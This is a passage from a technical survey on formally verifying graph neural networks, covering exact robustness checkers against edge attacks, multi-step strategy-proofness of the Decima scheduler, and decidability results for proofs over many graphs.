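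Working backwards helps most when the prediction is robust, because GNNEV always has to encode the whole network when there is a real attack. In tests on three-layer models with a budget of 2, it was faster on up to 82% of the robust cases, but the average savings were modest. On Cora with sum aggregation, the mean time over all nodes fell from 9.21 to 7.84 seconds. Working backwards helps less when classifying a whole graph, because even the last layer involves every node.

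### Searching over edges without a general solver

RobLight, by Lu, Tan and Benedikt, keeps the features fixed and searches directly over the edges. It begins with every candidate edge undecided and applies two quick tests:

1. Give every undecided edge its original status and run the model. If the predicted class has changed, the search has found an attack.
2. Compute interval bounds on the embeddings, allowing each undecided edge to be present or absent. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is at least as high as every rival's highest possible score, no attack exists among the remaining graphs.

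If neither test is conclusive, RobLight picks an undecided edge and splits the problem in two, with the edge present in one branch and absent in the other. The branch that changes the edge uses one unit of the budget. RobLight explores that branch first because it is more likely to contain an attack and has less budget left to search. When the budget runs out or no undecided edges remain, only one graph is left, and running the model on it gives the answer for that branch. The search is therefore exact, although the second test is incomplete.

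In the worst case, the number of branches doubles with every candidate edge. RobLight limits this growth by first deciding the edges closest to the target, because they affect the target's score most. It also reduces the computation in each branch by storing the embeddings and bounds it has already computed. Deciding the edge u→v affects v in the first layer, v and the nodes it sends messages to in the second, and so on. RobLight recomputes only those values and skips any node too far away to affect the target in the remaining layers.

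With sum or mean aggregation, RobLight can also get tighter bounds by multiplying each message by the weight matrix before combining the messages. The layer's output is the same in either order. Suppose an undecided edge carries the vector (1, 1) and the next step subtracts the second entry from the first. If RobLight aggregated first, it would bound each entry between 0 and 1, and their difference between −1 and 1. If it subtracts first, the message contributes exactly 0 whether or not the edge is present. Maximum aggregation does not allow this reordering, which is why it is the hardest of the three for RobLight.

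Lu, Tan and Benedikt measured what each improvement in RobLight contributes, using four-layer models and a budget of 10. For sum aggregation on Cora, RobLight averaged about 2 milliseconds on the tasks that all versions could solve. The average rose to 7 milliseconds without stored values, 21 milliseconds without the reordering, and 48 milliseconds without the rule for choosing edges. With none of the improvements, it was 5.1 seconds.

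Budget-aware bounds, by contrast, shrank RobLight's search very little and take extra time to compute. RobLight uses bounds only to decide when to abandon a branch. Budget-aware bounds are more useful in GNNEV and SCIP-MPNN because a mixed-integer program uses L and U in its constraints, so loose values weaken every linear problem it solves.

RobLight is also fast enough to find the robustness radius, the largest budget at which the attacker cannot change a prediction. For a four-layer model with sum aggregation on Cora, 1,447 of the 2,708 nodes kept their class however many edges the attacker deleted. Another 580 had a radius of zero. Only ten nodes had a finite radius of 5 or more, and RobLight ran out of time on 17. According to Lu, Tan and Benedikt, no earlier tool could compute the radius exactly.

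### How the exact tools compare

Lu, Tan and Benedikt compared the three tools on four-layer models with hidden vectors of length 32. An attacker could delete up to 1, 2, 5 or 10 edges, and each task had a limit of 300 seconds on a single thread. On Cora with sum aggregation, RobLight settled 10,826 of the 10,832 tasks that required robustness against every rival class, and GNNEV settled 8,122. On the tasks each tool settled, RobLight averaged 0.22 seconds and GNNEV averaged 23.27 seconds. These averages exclude the unsettled tasks, so they understate the difference.

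SCIP-MPNN can check a node's prediction against only one rival class, so the three-way comparison uses this weaker property. The table shows how many of Cora's 2,708 nodes each tool settled at each budget.

| Budget | RobLight | SCIP-MPNN | GNNEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,708 | 2,699 | 2,228 |
| 2 | 2,708 | 2,560 | 1,946 |
| 5 | 2,708 | 1,937 | 1,656 |
| 10 | 2,688 | 1,716 | 1,679 |
| Total | 10,812 | 8,912 | 7,509 |

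GNNEV comes last here, although Liu and colleagues had found it better than SCIP-MPNN on the same graph and the same weaker property. In their tests, GNNEV settled all 2,708 nodes at every budget from 1 to 50, while SCIP-MPNN failed to settle two nodes at a budget of 10 and two at a budget of 50. GNNEV was also faster on most nodes. At a budget of 10, it averaged 8.10 seconds, compared with 13.87 for SCIP-MPNN.

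In their experiment, Liu and colleagues used three-layer models and ran both tools on the commercial solver Gurobi, on a server with 252 GB of memory. Lu, Tan and Benedikt used four-layer models and limited each task to 8 GB. They ran SCIP-MPNN on the open-source solver SCIP because the tool's Gurobi version can return wrong answers.

Memory may account for part of GNNEV's poor results. At a budget of 1, it left 480 nodes unsettled but averaged only 21 seconds on the nodes it settled, far below the time limit. If slowness were the only problem, it would probably have settled more nodes close to the limit. The results do not establish which of the two encodings is better, because no test changed one condition at a time.

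RobLight's lead is much clearer, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it outperforms GNNEV. They point out that RobLight handles only edge changes and cannot produce an independently checkable proof, as some mixed-integer solvers can.

Classifying whole graphs was harder in both experiments, since every node contributes to the result. Lu, Tan and Benedikt used four-layer models with hidden vectors of length 16 and allowed edges to be added as well as deleted. RobLight settled all 1,128 of the single-rival tasks on MUTAG and 3,385 of 3,600 on ENZYMES, a set of protein graphs. SCIP-MPNN settled 478 on MUTAG and 672 on ENZYMES.

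Tasks are hardest at intermediate budgets, where attacks are rare enough to be difficult to find but there are already too many possible graphs to rule out an attack quickly. On 600 ENZYMES graphs with deletions only, GNNEV settled every task at a budget of 1 but only 152 at a budget of 5. At a budget of 50 it settled 544, because attacks had become easy to find. Only two of those 544 graphs were robust.

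### Enclosing every graph at once

A tool can avoid searching over the edges if it is allowed to return "unknown" in some cases. *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) lets node features and edges vary together and computes a single set that contains every possible output. If that set contains no forbidden output, the property holds on all the graphs. Otherwise, the result is "unknown".

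Their method replaces the choice between an absent and a present edge with a weight anywhere from 0 to 1. It represents the weights and features with polynomial zonotopes, which resemble the zonotopes of the previous section but can also contain products of the shared unknowns. Suppose an edge has weight z in [0, 1] and its message h lies in [1, 2]. Writing z = 0.5 + 0.5α and h = 1.5 + 0.5β, with α and β between −1 and 1, gives

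z·h = 0.75 + 0.75α + 0.25β + 0.25αβ

This equals h when α = 1 and 0 when α = −1. An ordinary zonotope cannot represent the term αβ and would have to replace it with a new, independent unknown. An absent edge could then appear to deliver a message between −0.5 and 0.5.

Keeping such products matters for the graph convolutional networks that Ladner and colleagues verify. These networks divide the message between nodes i and j by √(dᵢdⱼ), where d is a node's number of neighbours plus one, so removing an edge changes other messages too. In a triangle, for example, the message from node 1 to node 2 has weight 1/3. Removing the edge between nodes 1 and 3 raises that weight to 1/√6, or about 0.41.

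The method loses precision because it approximates the activation functions and the inverse square root, and because it includes graphs with fractional edge weights that could never occur. It also doesn't limit how many edges can change at once. If 20 edges are uncertain but at most two can fail together, only 211 graphs are possible, yet the enclosure covers all 1,048,576 combinations. The method is therefore better suited to modeling a power grid in which the state of certain lines is unknown than to modeling an attacker who can change only a few edges out of many.

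The running time is polynomial in the number of uncertain edges, whereas checking every graph separately takes exponential time. With nine uncertain edges, the enclosure took 96% less time than checking all 512 graphs one by one. However, according to Ladner and colleagues, the number of terms may grow with the cube of the number of uncertain edges in every round, so doubling the uncertain edges could multiply the terms by 64 in a two-round model and by 512 in a three-round model. The tool can merge terms to save time, but this loosens the enclosure.

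They tested on sets of protein graphs and on Cora, and marked up to 5% of a graph's edges as uncertain. On the protein graphs, they also let the features vary by 0.001. On Cora, they kept the features fixed and used models with two or three rounds. Discarding nodes that could no longer affect the target made verification on Cora up to seven times as fast.

GNNEV also accepts feature and edge changes in the same query, but Liu and colleagues tested the two separately. Their experiments therefore do not directly measure how much computation an exact answer requires when both can vary.

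### What GNNEV found in fraud detectors

Liu and colleagues used GNNEV to examine models that detect fraud on Amazon and Yelp. For each dataset, they sampled 1,000 nodes that the model classified correctly and checked how many edge changes it took to alter each prediction. Most predictions that could be altered needed at most three changes. In one case, adding a single edge made the Amazon model classify a fraudulent user as honest.

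On Amazon, the model with mean aggregation was the most accurate of the three but the least robust to both edge deletions and edge additions. Its test accuracy was 97.55%, compared with 96.19% for maximum aggregation and 95.97% for sum aggregation.

Liu and colleagues kept all the edges fixed and let one feature at a time take any value between its smallest and largest in the data. For the models with mean aggregation, changing the most influential feature altered the prediction in 75.8% of cases. On Yelp, changing any one of 13 of the 32 features was enough to change the class of half the nodes. These ranges are wide, and a fraudster may not control every feature, so the figures are better as a measure of the models' sensitivity than as a forecast of successful fraud.

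The sample also leaves out well-connected accounts. To keep the tasks manageable, Liu and colleagues chose only nodes with 2 to 200 others within three steps. The Amazon graph has about 29 edges per node, so accounts with so few others nearby are probably unusual. The results may not carry over to the most connected accounts, which are also the hardest to verify.

### Why the problem stays hard

Edge changes make verification hard even for a tiny model with known features. Lu, Tan and Benedikt prove this with a reduction from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

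Suppose a node receives edges from four nodes with the features 3, 5, 6 and −8, and let s be the sum of the features it receives. The first layer computes ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), and the second adds them to get the absolute value of s, which is the score of class 2. Class 1 always scores 1/2. With all four edges, s is 6 and the model predicts class 2. An attacker who may delete up to three edges can change the prediction only by making s zero. Deleting the edge from the node with feature 6 does this, because 3 + 5 − 8 = 0.

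With a longer list, finding an attack means finding numbers that add up to the target. The budget prevents the attacker from deleting every edge. Because subset-sum is NP-complete, so is finding an attack, even for one fixed two-layer model with sum or mean aggregation. For maximum aggregation, the paper's proof uses a model whose size grows with the list. The main text calls robustness itself NP-complete, but the appendix proves that it is coNP-complete. Anyone can check an attack by running the model once, but no comparably short check is known for every true claim of robustness.

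When edges may be added or removed, one run is enough to check the property on any single graph, but there are many possible graphs to check. This differs from the difficulty in the previous section, where the graph was fixed but the inputs to some ReLUs could have either sign.

In practice, the number of candidate edges matters as much as the budget, and Liu and colleagues name this number as GNNEV's main practical limitation. When they tested additions in node classification, they allowed only one randomly chosen new edge into each node. Even so, with maximum aggregation on CiteSeer, another citation graph, the number of unsettled nodes rose from 2 at a budget of 1 to 152 at a budget of 10. If every possible new edge were allowed, each of the graph's 3,312 nodes would have more than 3,000 candidates.

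The models are also small. Lu, Tan and Benedikt knew of no tool with exact results for graph neural networks beyond four layers and hidden vectors of length 32.

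## Proving a property over a sequence of decisions that change the graph

A scheduler's own decisions change the graph, whereas in the previous section an attacker changed it before the model ran. When Decima picks a stage, that stage eventually leaves the graph, and a later decision runs on what remains. A different graph unrolls into a different network, so a proof about one decision does not cover the next. But false information stays in the cluster's records and can benefit whoever supplied it several decisions later.

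### Traces and multi-step strategy-proofness

Wu and colleagues model the cluster as a function that takes the current graph and the chosen stage and returns the next graph. The function can remove or add nodes and apply affine changes to the remaining features, such as subtracting one from a count of waiting tasks. No new jobs arrive in their experiments, so nodes only disappear. A trace is the sequence of stages the scheduler picks from a given starting state.

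The definition of multi-step strategy-proofness starts from a concrete state with honest features and a job a that the scheduler does not pick in the next T steps. The owner of job a may overstate the duration and task count of its eligible stages, within limits like those in the single-step property. The scheduler is T-step strategy-proof for that state and job if no permitted overstatement produces a trace of at most T steps that includes a stage of job a. Setting T to 1 gives the single-step property.

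A small example shows why T separate single-step proofs are not enough. Jobs A, B and L have one stage each, and the owner of L chooses an exaggeration x between 0 (honest) and 1. The scores are:

| Jobs waiting | Score of A | Score of B | Score of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and L | 1 + x | 1.5 | 0.9 − x |
| A and L, after B has run | 1 + x | – | 0.9 − x |
| B and L, after A has run | – | 0.5 | 0.9 − x |

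The lie affects A's score, and A's departure affects B's score, because every score depends on a summary of the whole cluster. With honest features, the scheduler picks B and then A. Job L cannot go first, since it never scores more than 0.9. If B goes first, A beats L in the second step. A can go first only if x is at least 0.5. L then scores at most 0.4 and loses to B in the second step. The scheduler is therefore two-step strategy-proof.

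The state in which B and L are waiting never occurs in the honest run, so single-step proofs for the states in that run don't cover it. If B scored 0.3 in that state instead of 0.5, those proofs would still succeed, but an exaggeration of 0.55 would make the scheduler pick A and then L.

### Enumerating the traces

The verifier vegas searches through the possible traces. It keeps a stack of partial traces, which at first holds only the empty trace, and repeatedly takes one off and does one of three things:

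1. If the trace already violates the property, vegas stops. For strategy-proofness, this means that the trace includes a stage of the liar's job.
2. If no continuation of the trace can violate the property, vegas discards it. A trace that reaches T steps without the liar's job is one such case.
3. Otherwise, vegas finds every stage that the scheduler could pick next under some permitted lie, and adds one longer trace to the stack for each.

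If the stack empties without a violation, the property holds. For some properties, vegas can discard traces much earlier. Wu and colleagues give the example "stage 5 never runs before stage 3", for which vegas can stop checking a trace once stage 3 has run.

To find the possible next stages, vegas uses its single-step verifier to try to prove, for each eligible stage, that some other stage always scores at least as high. If the proof fails, the scheduler might pick that stage. Stages of the same job usually have the same result, so vegas first uses the node abstraction described earlier to try to rule them out together. Unlike an ordinary single-step query, this query continues after the first counterexample because the search needs every possible next stage.

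If the scheduler has at most K possible picks at each step and the longest trace has R steps, there are at most K^R traces. Five jobs with two eligible stages each give K = 10, so five steps allow up to 100,000 traces. Checking strategy-proofness requires somewhat fewer, because the search stops if it reaches the liar's job. If eight picks remain at every step, vegas has up to 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 + 4,096 = 4,681 partial traces to extend, and each extension requires several proofs.

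Different traces can lead to the same graph, but an exact search cannot simply merge them. In the example, the orders A then B and B then A both leave only L waiting. But A can go first only when x is at least 0.5, and B only when x is at most 0.5, so the search must consider a different set of lies for each trace.

### Three ways to encode the earlier decisions

Wu and colleagues compare three encodings, which differ in how much of the trace each query includes.

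The smallest encoding contains only the network for the current graph, with the features updated to reflect the earlier picks. It omits the condition that the scheduler would have made those picks. This is sound because the encoding allows every lie that could have led to the current graph, but it also allows lies that could not. In the example, after A has run, it still allows x = 0.1, for which L scores 0.8 and beats B. The verifier therefore cannot rule out A followed by L and returns "unknown", even though a lie of 0.1 would have made the scheduler pick B first.

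An exact encoding can include a full copy of the unrolled network for each earlier step and require the stage picked at that step to have had the highest score. In the example, this adds 1 + x ≥ 1.5, which rules out x = 0.1. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) write in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that reasoning about several consecutive runs of any learned controller is difficult because it is like verifying a much larger network. For Decima with five jobs, a query about the fifth decision would typically have nearly 30,000 activations.

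The third encoding, which Wu and colleagues call proof transfer, is also exact but copies only what has changed. Messages travel along edges, and no edge joins two jobs, so a job's embeddings depend only on its own edges and features. If these are the same at two steps, the embeddings are too, and the encoding can reuse the first step's neurons instead of adding a second copy. This also avoids the loss of precision, described earlier, that comes from bounding identical ReLUs separately.

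Both the edges and the features have to match. Some of Decima's features describe executors, so moving an executor from one job to another can change the features of both jobs. A change in a feature that every stage shares, such as the number of available executors, would force the verifier to encode every job again. Wu and colleagues observe that only a small subset of the jobs changes between decisions.

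The global summary of the cluster limits how much the encoding can reuse. An unchanged job keeps its embeddings and its job summary, but the global summary, which Mao and colleagues use in every score, depends on all the jobs. The verifier therefore has to recompute it after every decision and rescore every eligible stage, including those in unchanged jobs. It can still reuse the terms that unchanged jobs contribute to the global summary, because the summary applies a function to each job summary separately and then adds the results.

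Scoring ten eligible stages takes 560 activations, about a tenth of those in a typical five-job network, because the scoring network that Wu and colleagues trained has hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. Most of the saving comes from message passing. With five jobs of equal size and one changed job per decision, five full copies of the network include message passing for 25 jobs, whereas proof transfer needs it for only nine: five at the first step and one at each of the next four.

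The saving would disappear in a model that fed the global summary back into message passing, since every embedding would then change at every step. It would also shrink on a connected graph, such as a power grid. But if message passing ran for a fixed number of rounds, a verifier could still reuse the embeddings of nodes too far away for the change to reach.

Proof transfer reuses parts of the encoding, not a finished proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) does transfer proofs. Its tool, IVAN, records how a verifier split a problem into cases for one network and uses that record to verify a slightly modified network faster. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) keeps the network fixed and reuses combinations of choices that a solver has already ruled out. Trace enumeration could also reuse such combinations. Extending a trace only adds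 constraints to the exact encoding, so any combination that was impossible for the shorter trace remains impossible for the longer one.

### Results over five decisions

Wu and colleagues tested the encodings on 55 starting states with five jobs each. To find these states, they ran 100 simulations of Decima, each until it had scheduled a third of the stages, and looked for decisions in which the second-placed job was close behind the first and a permitted lie could lead to more than one pick. They took the state at each of these decisions and the states two and four decisions earlier. A lie could inflate the reported features up to tenfold, and each verification run had a two-hour limit.

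They first measured how long it took to list every possible trace of five steps:

| Encoding | Average time | Timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 350 seconds | 0 of 55 |
| Full copy per step | 3,582 seconds | 15 of 55 |
| Proof transfer | 1,129 seconds | 0 of 55 |

Proof transfer was about three times as fast as full copies, close to the 25-to-9 ratio in the rough count above. The true advantage is larger, because the average for full copies counts each timeout as exactly two hours.

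The current-step encoding was the fastest on average, but it followed impossible traces from 30 of the 55 starting states. From one state it visited 203 traces when only two were possible. Wu and colleagues then used those 30 states to compare the encoding with proof transfer on two properties, five-step strategy-proofness and 2-locality. 2-locality requires that when the scheduler switches to a job with at least two stages left, its next pick is from the same job.

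| Property | Proved, current step only | Proved, proof transfer | Refuted, proof transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-step strategy-proofness | 19 | 22 | 8 |
| 2-locality | 8 | 13 | 17 |

Proof transfer settled every case. The current-step encoding cannot refute a property, because the violations it finds may be impossible. It left 11 strategy-proofness queries open, three about true properties and eight about false ones. It averaged about 13 minutes when it found a proof, while proof transfer averaged about 26 minutes per query. It would be sensible to try the current-step encoding first and use proof transfer only for the queries it leaves open.

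The eight refutations are more than a quarter of the strategy-proofness queries, a much higher share than in the single-step tests. A liar has more chances to gain over five decisions, but the researchers also chose the starting states differently, picking the 30 where the lie made the traces hardest to predict. The share is therefore not an estimate of how often lying succeeds on a real cluster.

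Locality is optional for a scheduler. Wu and colleagues tested it because keeping an executor on the same job can improve performance, and they wanted to know whether this explained Decima's good results. The 17 refutations suggest that other factors contribute.

Verifying controllers that process camera images involves a similar trade-off between precision and computing time. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) compares analysing a braking system one, two or three steps at a time. For a convolutional controller that acts ten times a second, analysing three steps at a time instead of one increased the number of states proved safe from 390 to 5,739, but increased the computing time on a graphics processor from about 125 hours to 374.

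### Beyond five decisions

There has been little further work on multi-step verification of graph-based controllers. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists no method for graph neural networks in its comparison of verifiers for learned controllers. The survey also reports that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks and that its main bottleneck is scalability.

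The multi-step results on Decima are also harder to reproduce than the single-step ones, because the instructions published with *vegas* cover only the 298 single-step queries. The instructions also show that the engine is built on the verifier Marabou, so Tumlin and colleagues were right to describe the Decima work as an encoding for Marabou. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) presents Decima as one of the tool's applications and explains that users can encode the scheduler by hand, because graph neural networks are difficult to express in ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks.

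Proofs for ordinary networks can already cover runs of any length. Amir and colleagues use k-induction, which checks whether any k consecutive steps, starting from any state, can end in a violation. If they cannot, no run of k steps or more can end in a violation, and a separate check covers shorter runs. They applied their tool to systems including DeepRM, another learned scheduler. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) also covers properties without a time limit, for groups of agents that have memory and interact with an uncertain environment.

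Applying k-induction to Decima would be much harder, because "any state" would include any set of jobs, and the GNN unrolls into a different feed-forward network for each set. For strategy-proofness, the verifier would also have to encode the honest run, as in the global property described earlier.

Some researchers build the guarantee into a graph-based controller instead of verifying the controller after training. *Distributed Control of Network Systems* (2025) restricts training to controllers that are stable by design. *GCBF+* (2024) trains a collision-avoiding controller for groups of robots or vehicles together with a candidate barrier function, a certificate meant to show that the system stays within a safe region. The model accepts a varying number of neighbours, so it can run on groups of different sizes. But a learned certificate must itself be proved correct, and Marzari and colleagues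 point out that this moves the verification problem to the certificate instead of removing it.

Another option is to check each output before using it. In *Schedulable Job-Level Dependencies for Cause-Effect Chains via Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a graph neural network proposes constraints on the order in which tasks run, and exact checks test whether data stays fresh enough and whether every task can meet its deadline. If a proposal fails, the program tries another. Nobody has to verify the network, because the checks do not depend on how it produced the proposal. A program can check deadlines from the proposed schedule and the task timings, but it could not check strategy-proofness from the reported features alone, because that requires knowing what the scheduler would have done if the user had been honest.

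## Extending a proof from one graph to many

All the proofs so far start from a known graph, but a model in use keeps receiving new graphs, and a scheduler may never receive the same one twice. How far a proof extends beyond its starting graph depends mostly on whether the model makes a prediction about one node or the whole graph.

### Graphs that need no new proof

A proof about one graph also covers every renumbering of its nodes, which saves work. There are 3,781,503 directed acyclic graphs on six numbered nodes, but only 5,984 if we ignore the numbering, so one proof covers about 632 numbered graphs on average.

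With fixed-round message passing, a proof can also extend to a smaller graph. Suppose a verifier has proved a property of one node's final embedding on a ring of six nodes, where each node sends a message to the next, for all features between 0 and 1. The property then also holds on a ring of three. If the small ring has features p, q and r, the large ring can have features p, q, r, p, q, r, which the proof already covers. Matching nodes start with the same features and receive the same messages in every round, so they end with the same embeddings. The reverse does not work with three or more rounds, because a proof on the small ring covers only large rings whose features repeat in this way.

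### One proof per graph

Checking every graph in a class separately quickly becomes impractical. For directed acyclic graphs, ignoring node names, the number of proofs grows as follows.

| Nodes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 1 | 2 | 6 | 31 | 302 | 5,984 |

At one second per proof, verifying every graph with up to six nodes would take less than two hours, but verifying every graph with exactly ten nodes would take about 37,000 years. A single job in the Decima tests already has about nine stages.

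The candidate edges from the section on edge changes can replace the list. The nodes of any directed acyclic graph can be ordered so that every edge runs from an earlier node to a later one. A single network with six ordered nodes and all 15 forward edges as candidates therefore covers all 5,984 graphs. If the property concerns one node's embedding, that node can go last, because nodes that cannot reach it have no effect on it.

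This reduces the job to one query, but the query can be very hard. Fifteen candidate edges allow 32,768 combinations, and the 45 possible edges between ten nodes allow about 35 trillion. The advantage over checking a list of graphs one by one is that a single good bound may rule out millions of combinations at once.

### Replacing a neighbourhood by a tree

A proof about a single node is much easier to extend to other graphs if the model runs a fixed number of rounds, K. Only paths of at most K edges ending at that node can then affect its embedding. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, use this fact to cover graphs of every size.

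The method replaces the target node's surroundings with a tree. The target is the root, with one child for each incoming edge. Each child has one child for each of its own incoming edges, and so on for K levels. A node that can reach the target along several paths appears once for each path. Every copy starts with the original's features and receives the same messages as the original for as long as those messages can still affect the root, so the root ends with the target's embedding. Cycles cause no difficulty, because the tree stops after K levels.

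If each node has at most three incoming edges, there are only finitely many such trees. Let T(K) be the number of shapes with up to K levels below the root. A root has at most three subtrees, each of which can have any of T(K − 1) shapes, and their order doesn't matter. This gives

T(K) = C( T(K − 1) + 3, 3 ),  with T(0) = 1

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three things out of n. The result is 4 shapes for one round, 35 for two and 8,436 for three. The largest three-round tree has 40 nodes.

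The verification algorithm unrolls the model on each tree and passes the resulting network to a complete verifier for feed-forward networks. If the property holds on all 8,436 trees, it holds for every node of every graph, of any size, with at most three incoming edges per node. If it fails on some tree, the counterexample is real, since the tree is itself a graph in this class. The problem is therefore decidable, meaning that some algorithm always stops with the correct answer.

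Sälzer and Lange work with undirected graphs, where the count is lower. A node's parent in the tree already counts as one of its three neighbours, so every node except the root has at most two children. That leaves 4, 20 and 286 shapes. (A model that scales messages by the sender's number of neighbours needs one more level, so that the tree records those numbers.)

Checking 8,436 trees at ten seconds per query would take a single thread about 23 hours. A single query can instead cover all the shapes if the network is built on the 40-node tree, with its 39 edges as candidates. The number of shapes rises steeply with the number of rounds and neighbours. A fourth round brings it to about 100 billion. With up to ten incoming edges per node, there are 11 shapes for one round, 352,716 for two and more than 10⁴⁸ for three.

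The method suits properties that make sense on any graph. For example, a fraud detector might have to flag every account that sends at least 100 messages a minute, whatever its neighbours do. Sälzer and Lange also allow conditions on the features of nodes within a fixed distance of the target.

A tree can be too general if only one graph matters. Suppose node a has edges to nodes b and c, and both have edges to node d. Features are 0 or 1, and the model adds incoming values in each of two rounds. Node d ends with twice the feature of a, so its value is never 1. The tree for d contains two copies of a, and if one has feature 0 and the other has feature 1, the root's value is 1. The property "the value is never 1" therefore holds on the original graph but not for every graph in the class.

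The argument fails when messages are passed in dependency order, because a chain of fifty stages needs a tree with forty-nine levels below the root, and the class of graphs may contain longer chains. Capping the number of rounds, as the Decima implementation appears to do, would remove this obstacle, but the cluster-wide summary included in every score would remain a separate obstacle.

### From "is this graph" to "contains this graph"

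When the shapes cannot all be listed, one option is to study only those that matter most in practice. GNN-Infer, a tool by Nguyen and colleagues, finds these shapes in the training data, then tries to generalise what it proves about them.

It uses the explanation tool GNNExplainer to score how much each node and edge contributes to a prediction, and keeps those that score above 0.8. A pattern-mining program then finds the subgraphs that recur across many predictions. For breadth-first search, these are a single node and a pair of nodes joined by an edge.

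GNN-Infer uses its conversion theorem to unroll the model on each of these subgraphs. It runs the unrolled network on every occurrence of the subgraph in the data and records which ReLUs are active and which entry is largest in each maximum. PROPHECY, a tool that infers properties of feed-forward networks, turns the recurring patterns into rules, and the verifier Marabou proves them. Each rule has the form "if the graph is exactly S and its features meet certain conditions, the output meets a certain condition".

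Such a rule is correct but of little use on its own, because real input graphs rarely consist of just two nodes and an edge. GNN-Infer relaxes the condition "the graph is S" to "the graph contains S". The relaxed rule applies to graphs of any size, but the original proof does not cover it.

Relaxing a rule proved on one graph so that it covers other graphs can make it false. In the breadth-first-search model, a node becomes visited if any node with an edge into it is visited. On a graph with only nodes 2 and 0 and an edge from 2 to 0, Marabou can prove that if both nodes are unvisited, node 0 stays unvisited. The seven-node example graph also contains this edge, and both nodes are unvisited, so the relaxed rule predicts that node 0 stays unvisited. But node 1 is visited and also has an edge to node 0, so node 0 becomes visited.

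Some rules still hold when the graph changes. If node 2 is visited, node 0 becomes visited in every graph that contains the edge between them, because adding edges cannot lower a maximum. The same reasoning applies to any model with sum or maximum aggregation whose messages are never negative and whose functions never decrease when an input rises. For these models, a lower bound proved on a subgraph holds in every graph that contains it. Training usually produces some negative weights, so most models do not meet these conditions.

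GNN-Infer takes a statistical approach instead. For each occurrence of S in the data, it computes the values that the model's first layer aggregates at each node, once within S alone and once in the full graph. It then trains a small decision tree on these values and the differences between them to predict when the relaxed rule holds. If the output is a number rather than a class, GNN-Infer fits a linear correction to the predicted value.

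In the example, the rule that an unvisited node stays unvisited matches nodes 0, 2, 3 and 4 but holds only for nodes 2 and 4. The decision tree gives a condition for when the rule holds, which is that the maximum over the incoming neighbours is 0. In this case the condition is exactly right because it repeats the model's computation.

A condition learned from examples may fail on a graph unlike any of them. First-layer values also contain no information about nodes more than one step outside S, although those nodes can affect the output of a model with two or three layers. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call the results "likely properties". They count a rule about classes as likely correct if it holds in more than 90% of the cases it matches.

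To test the method, they built models that reproduce three classic graph algorithms exactly and listed 13 properties that the models were known to have. GNN-Infer recovered eight:

| Algorithm | Known properties | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 3 | 3 |
| Depth-first search | 6 | 2 |
| Bellman-Ford shortest paths | 4 | 3 |

Two of the researchers judged whether each inferred rule was equivalent to a known one. For the other five properties, GNN-Infer found only approximations, including a set of 89 likely rules for four depth-first-search properties. It had trouble with conditions about all of a node's neighbours, such as "no neighbour is unvisited", and replaced them with thresholds that fit the data.

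On models with planted backdoors, the rules held in 97.0% to 99.8% of matching cases for three of the four combinations of model and dataset. For the fourth, a graph convolutional network on the citation graph PubMed, they held in 79.7%. Nguyen and colleagues also used the rules to detect and remove the subgraphs that trigger a backdoor. They report that this defence is up to 30 times better than existing ones at reducing the attack's success rate. In their best case, the rate fell only from 99.6% to 83.4%.

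For a sample of 1,000 graphs, finding the influential subgraphs takes about two hours and analysing them takes another two. Converting the model takes less than a second of that.

The inferred rules are probably most useful as suggestions for what to prove. If a likely rule concerns one node and the graphs have few edges per node, a verifier can try to prove it by checking it on every tree of incoming paths.

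### Why no algorithm works for every whole-graph prediction

Trees of incoming paths do not help with a model that classifies whole graphs, because such a model adds up the final embeddings of all the nodes. If the six-node ring from the start of this section repeats the features of the three-node ring, every node has the same tree and embedding as its counterpart, but the total is twice as large. A limit on the total can therefore hold on one ring and fail on the other. To bound the total, a verifier would need the number of times each tree occurs, which has no upper limit in a class of graphs of unlimited size.

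Sälzer and Lange prove that no cleverer method can fully overcome this. There is no algorithm that takes any whole-graph model and any output condition and always answers correctly whether some graph leads to an output that meets the condition. The theorem holds under fairly modest assumptions:

- The input set places no limit on the number of nodes. It may limit each node to four neighbours.
- Node features can be arbitrarily large whole numbers, and the model computes with exact arithmetic.
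- The model uses sum aggregation and ReLU, and it adds up all final embeddings before the last step. One round of message passing is enough.

The proof relies on a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. There are a few kinds of tile, each with one word on top and one below, and each kind can be used any number of times. The task is to lay tiles in a row so that the top and bottom spell the same text. With the tiles aab/aa, b/abb and ba/bb, the order first, third, first, second works, because both rows read aabbaaabb. Some sets of tiles have no solution, and no algorithm can determine for every set whether a solution exists.

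Sälzer and Lange show how to turn any set of tiles into a model that outputs 0 on some graph exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

1. A graph represents a proposed solution. One chain of nodes holds the letters of the top row and another holds those of the bottom row, with an edge between letters in the same position. A third chain lists the tiles, and each tile has edges to the two letters where its words begin.
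2. Each node checks its own part of the solution by adding up its neighbours' features. It produces 0 if everything fits and a positive penalty if not. To check that x is at most m, for example, the network computes ReLU(x − m) − ReLU(x − m − 1), which is 0 when x ≤ m and rises to 1 at x = m + 1.
3. Each node also carries its position in its chain as a feature. For a node in the middle of a chain, the neighbours' positions must add up to twice its own.
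4. The final step adds up the whole graph. It checks that each chain has one start and one end and that the number of nodes in a chain equals the position of its last node. This rules out extra closed loops that would pass the local checks.

Penalties are never negative, so they add up to 0 only if every check succeeds. An algorithm that could always decide whether the model can output 0 would therefore solve Post's problem, which is impossible. With a small change to the model, the same proof shows that no algorithm can always decide whether a whole-graph classifier gives the same class to every graph in such an input set.

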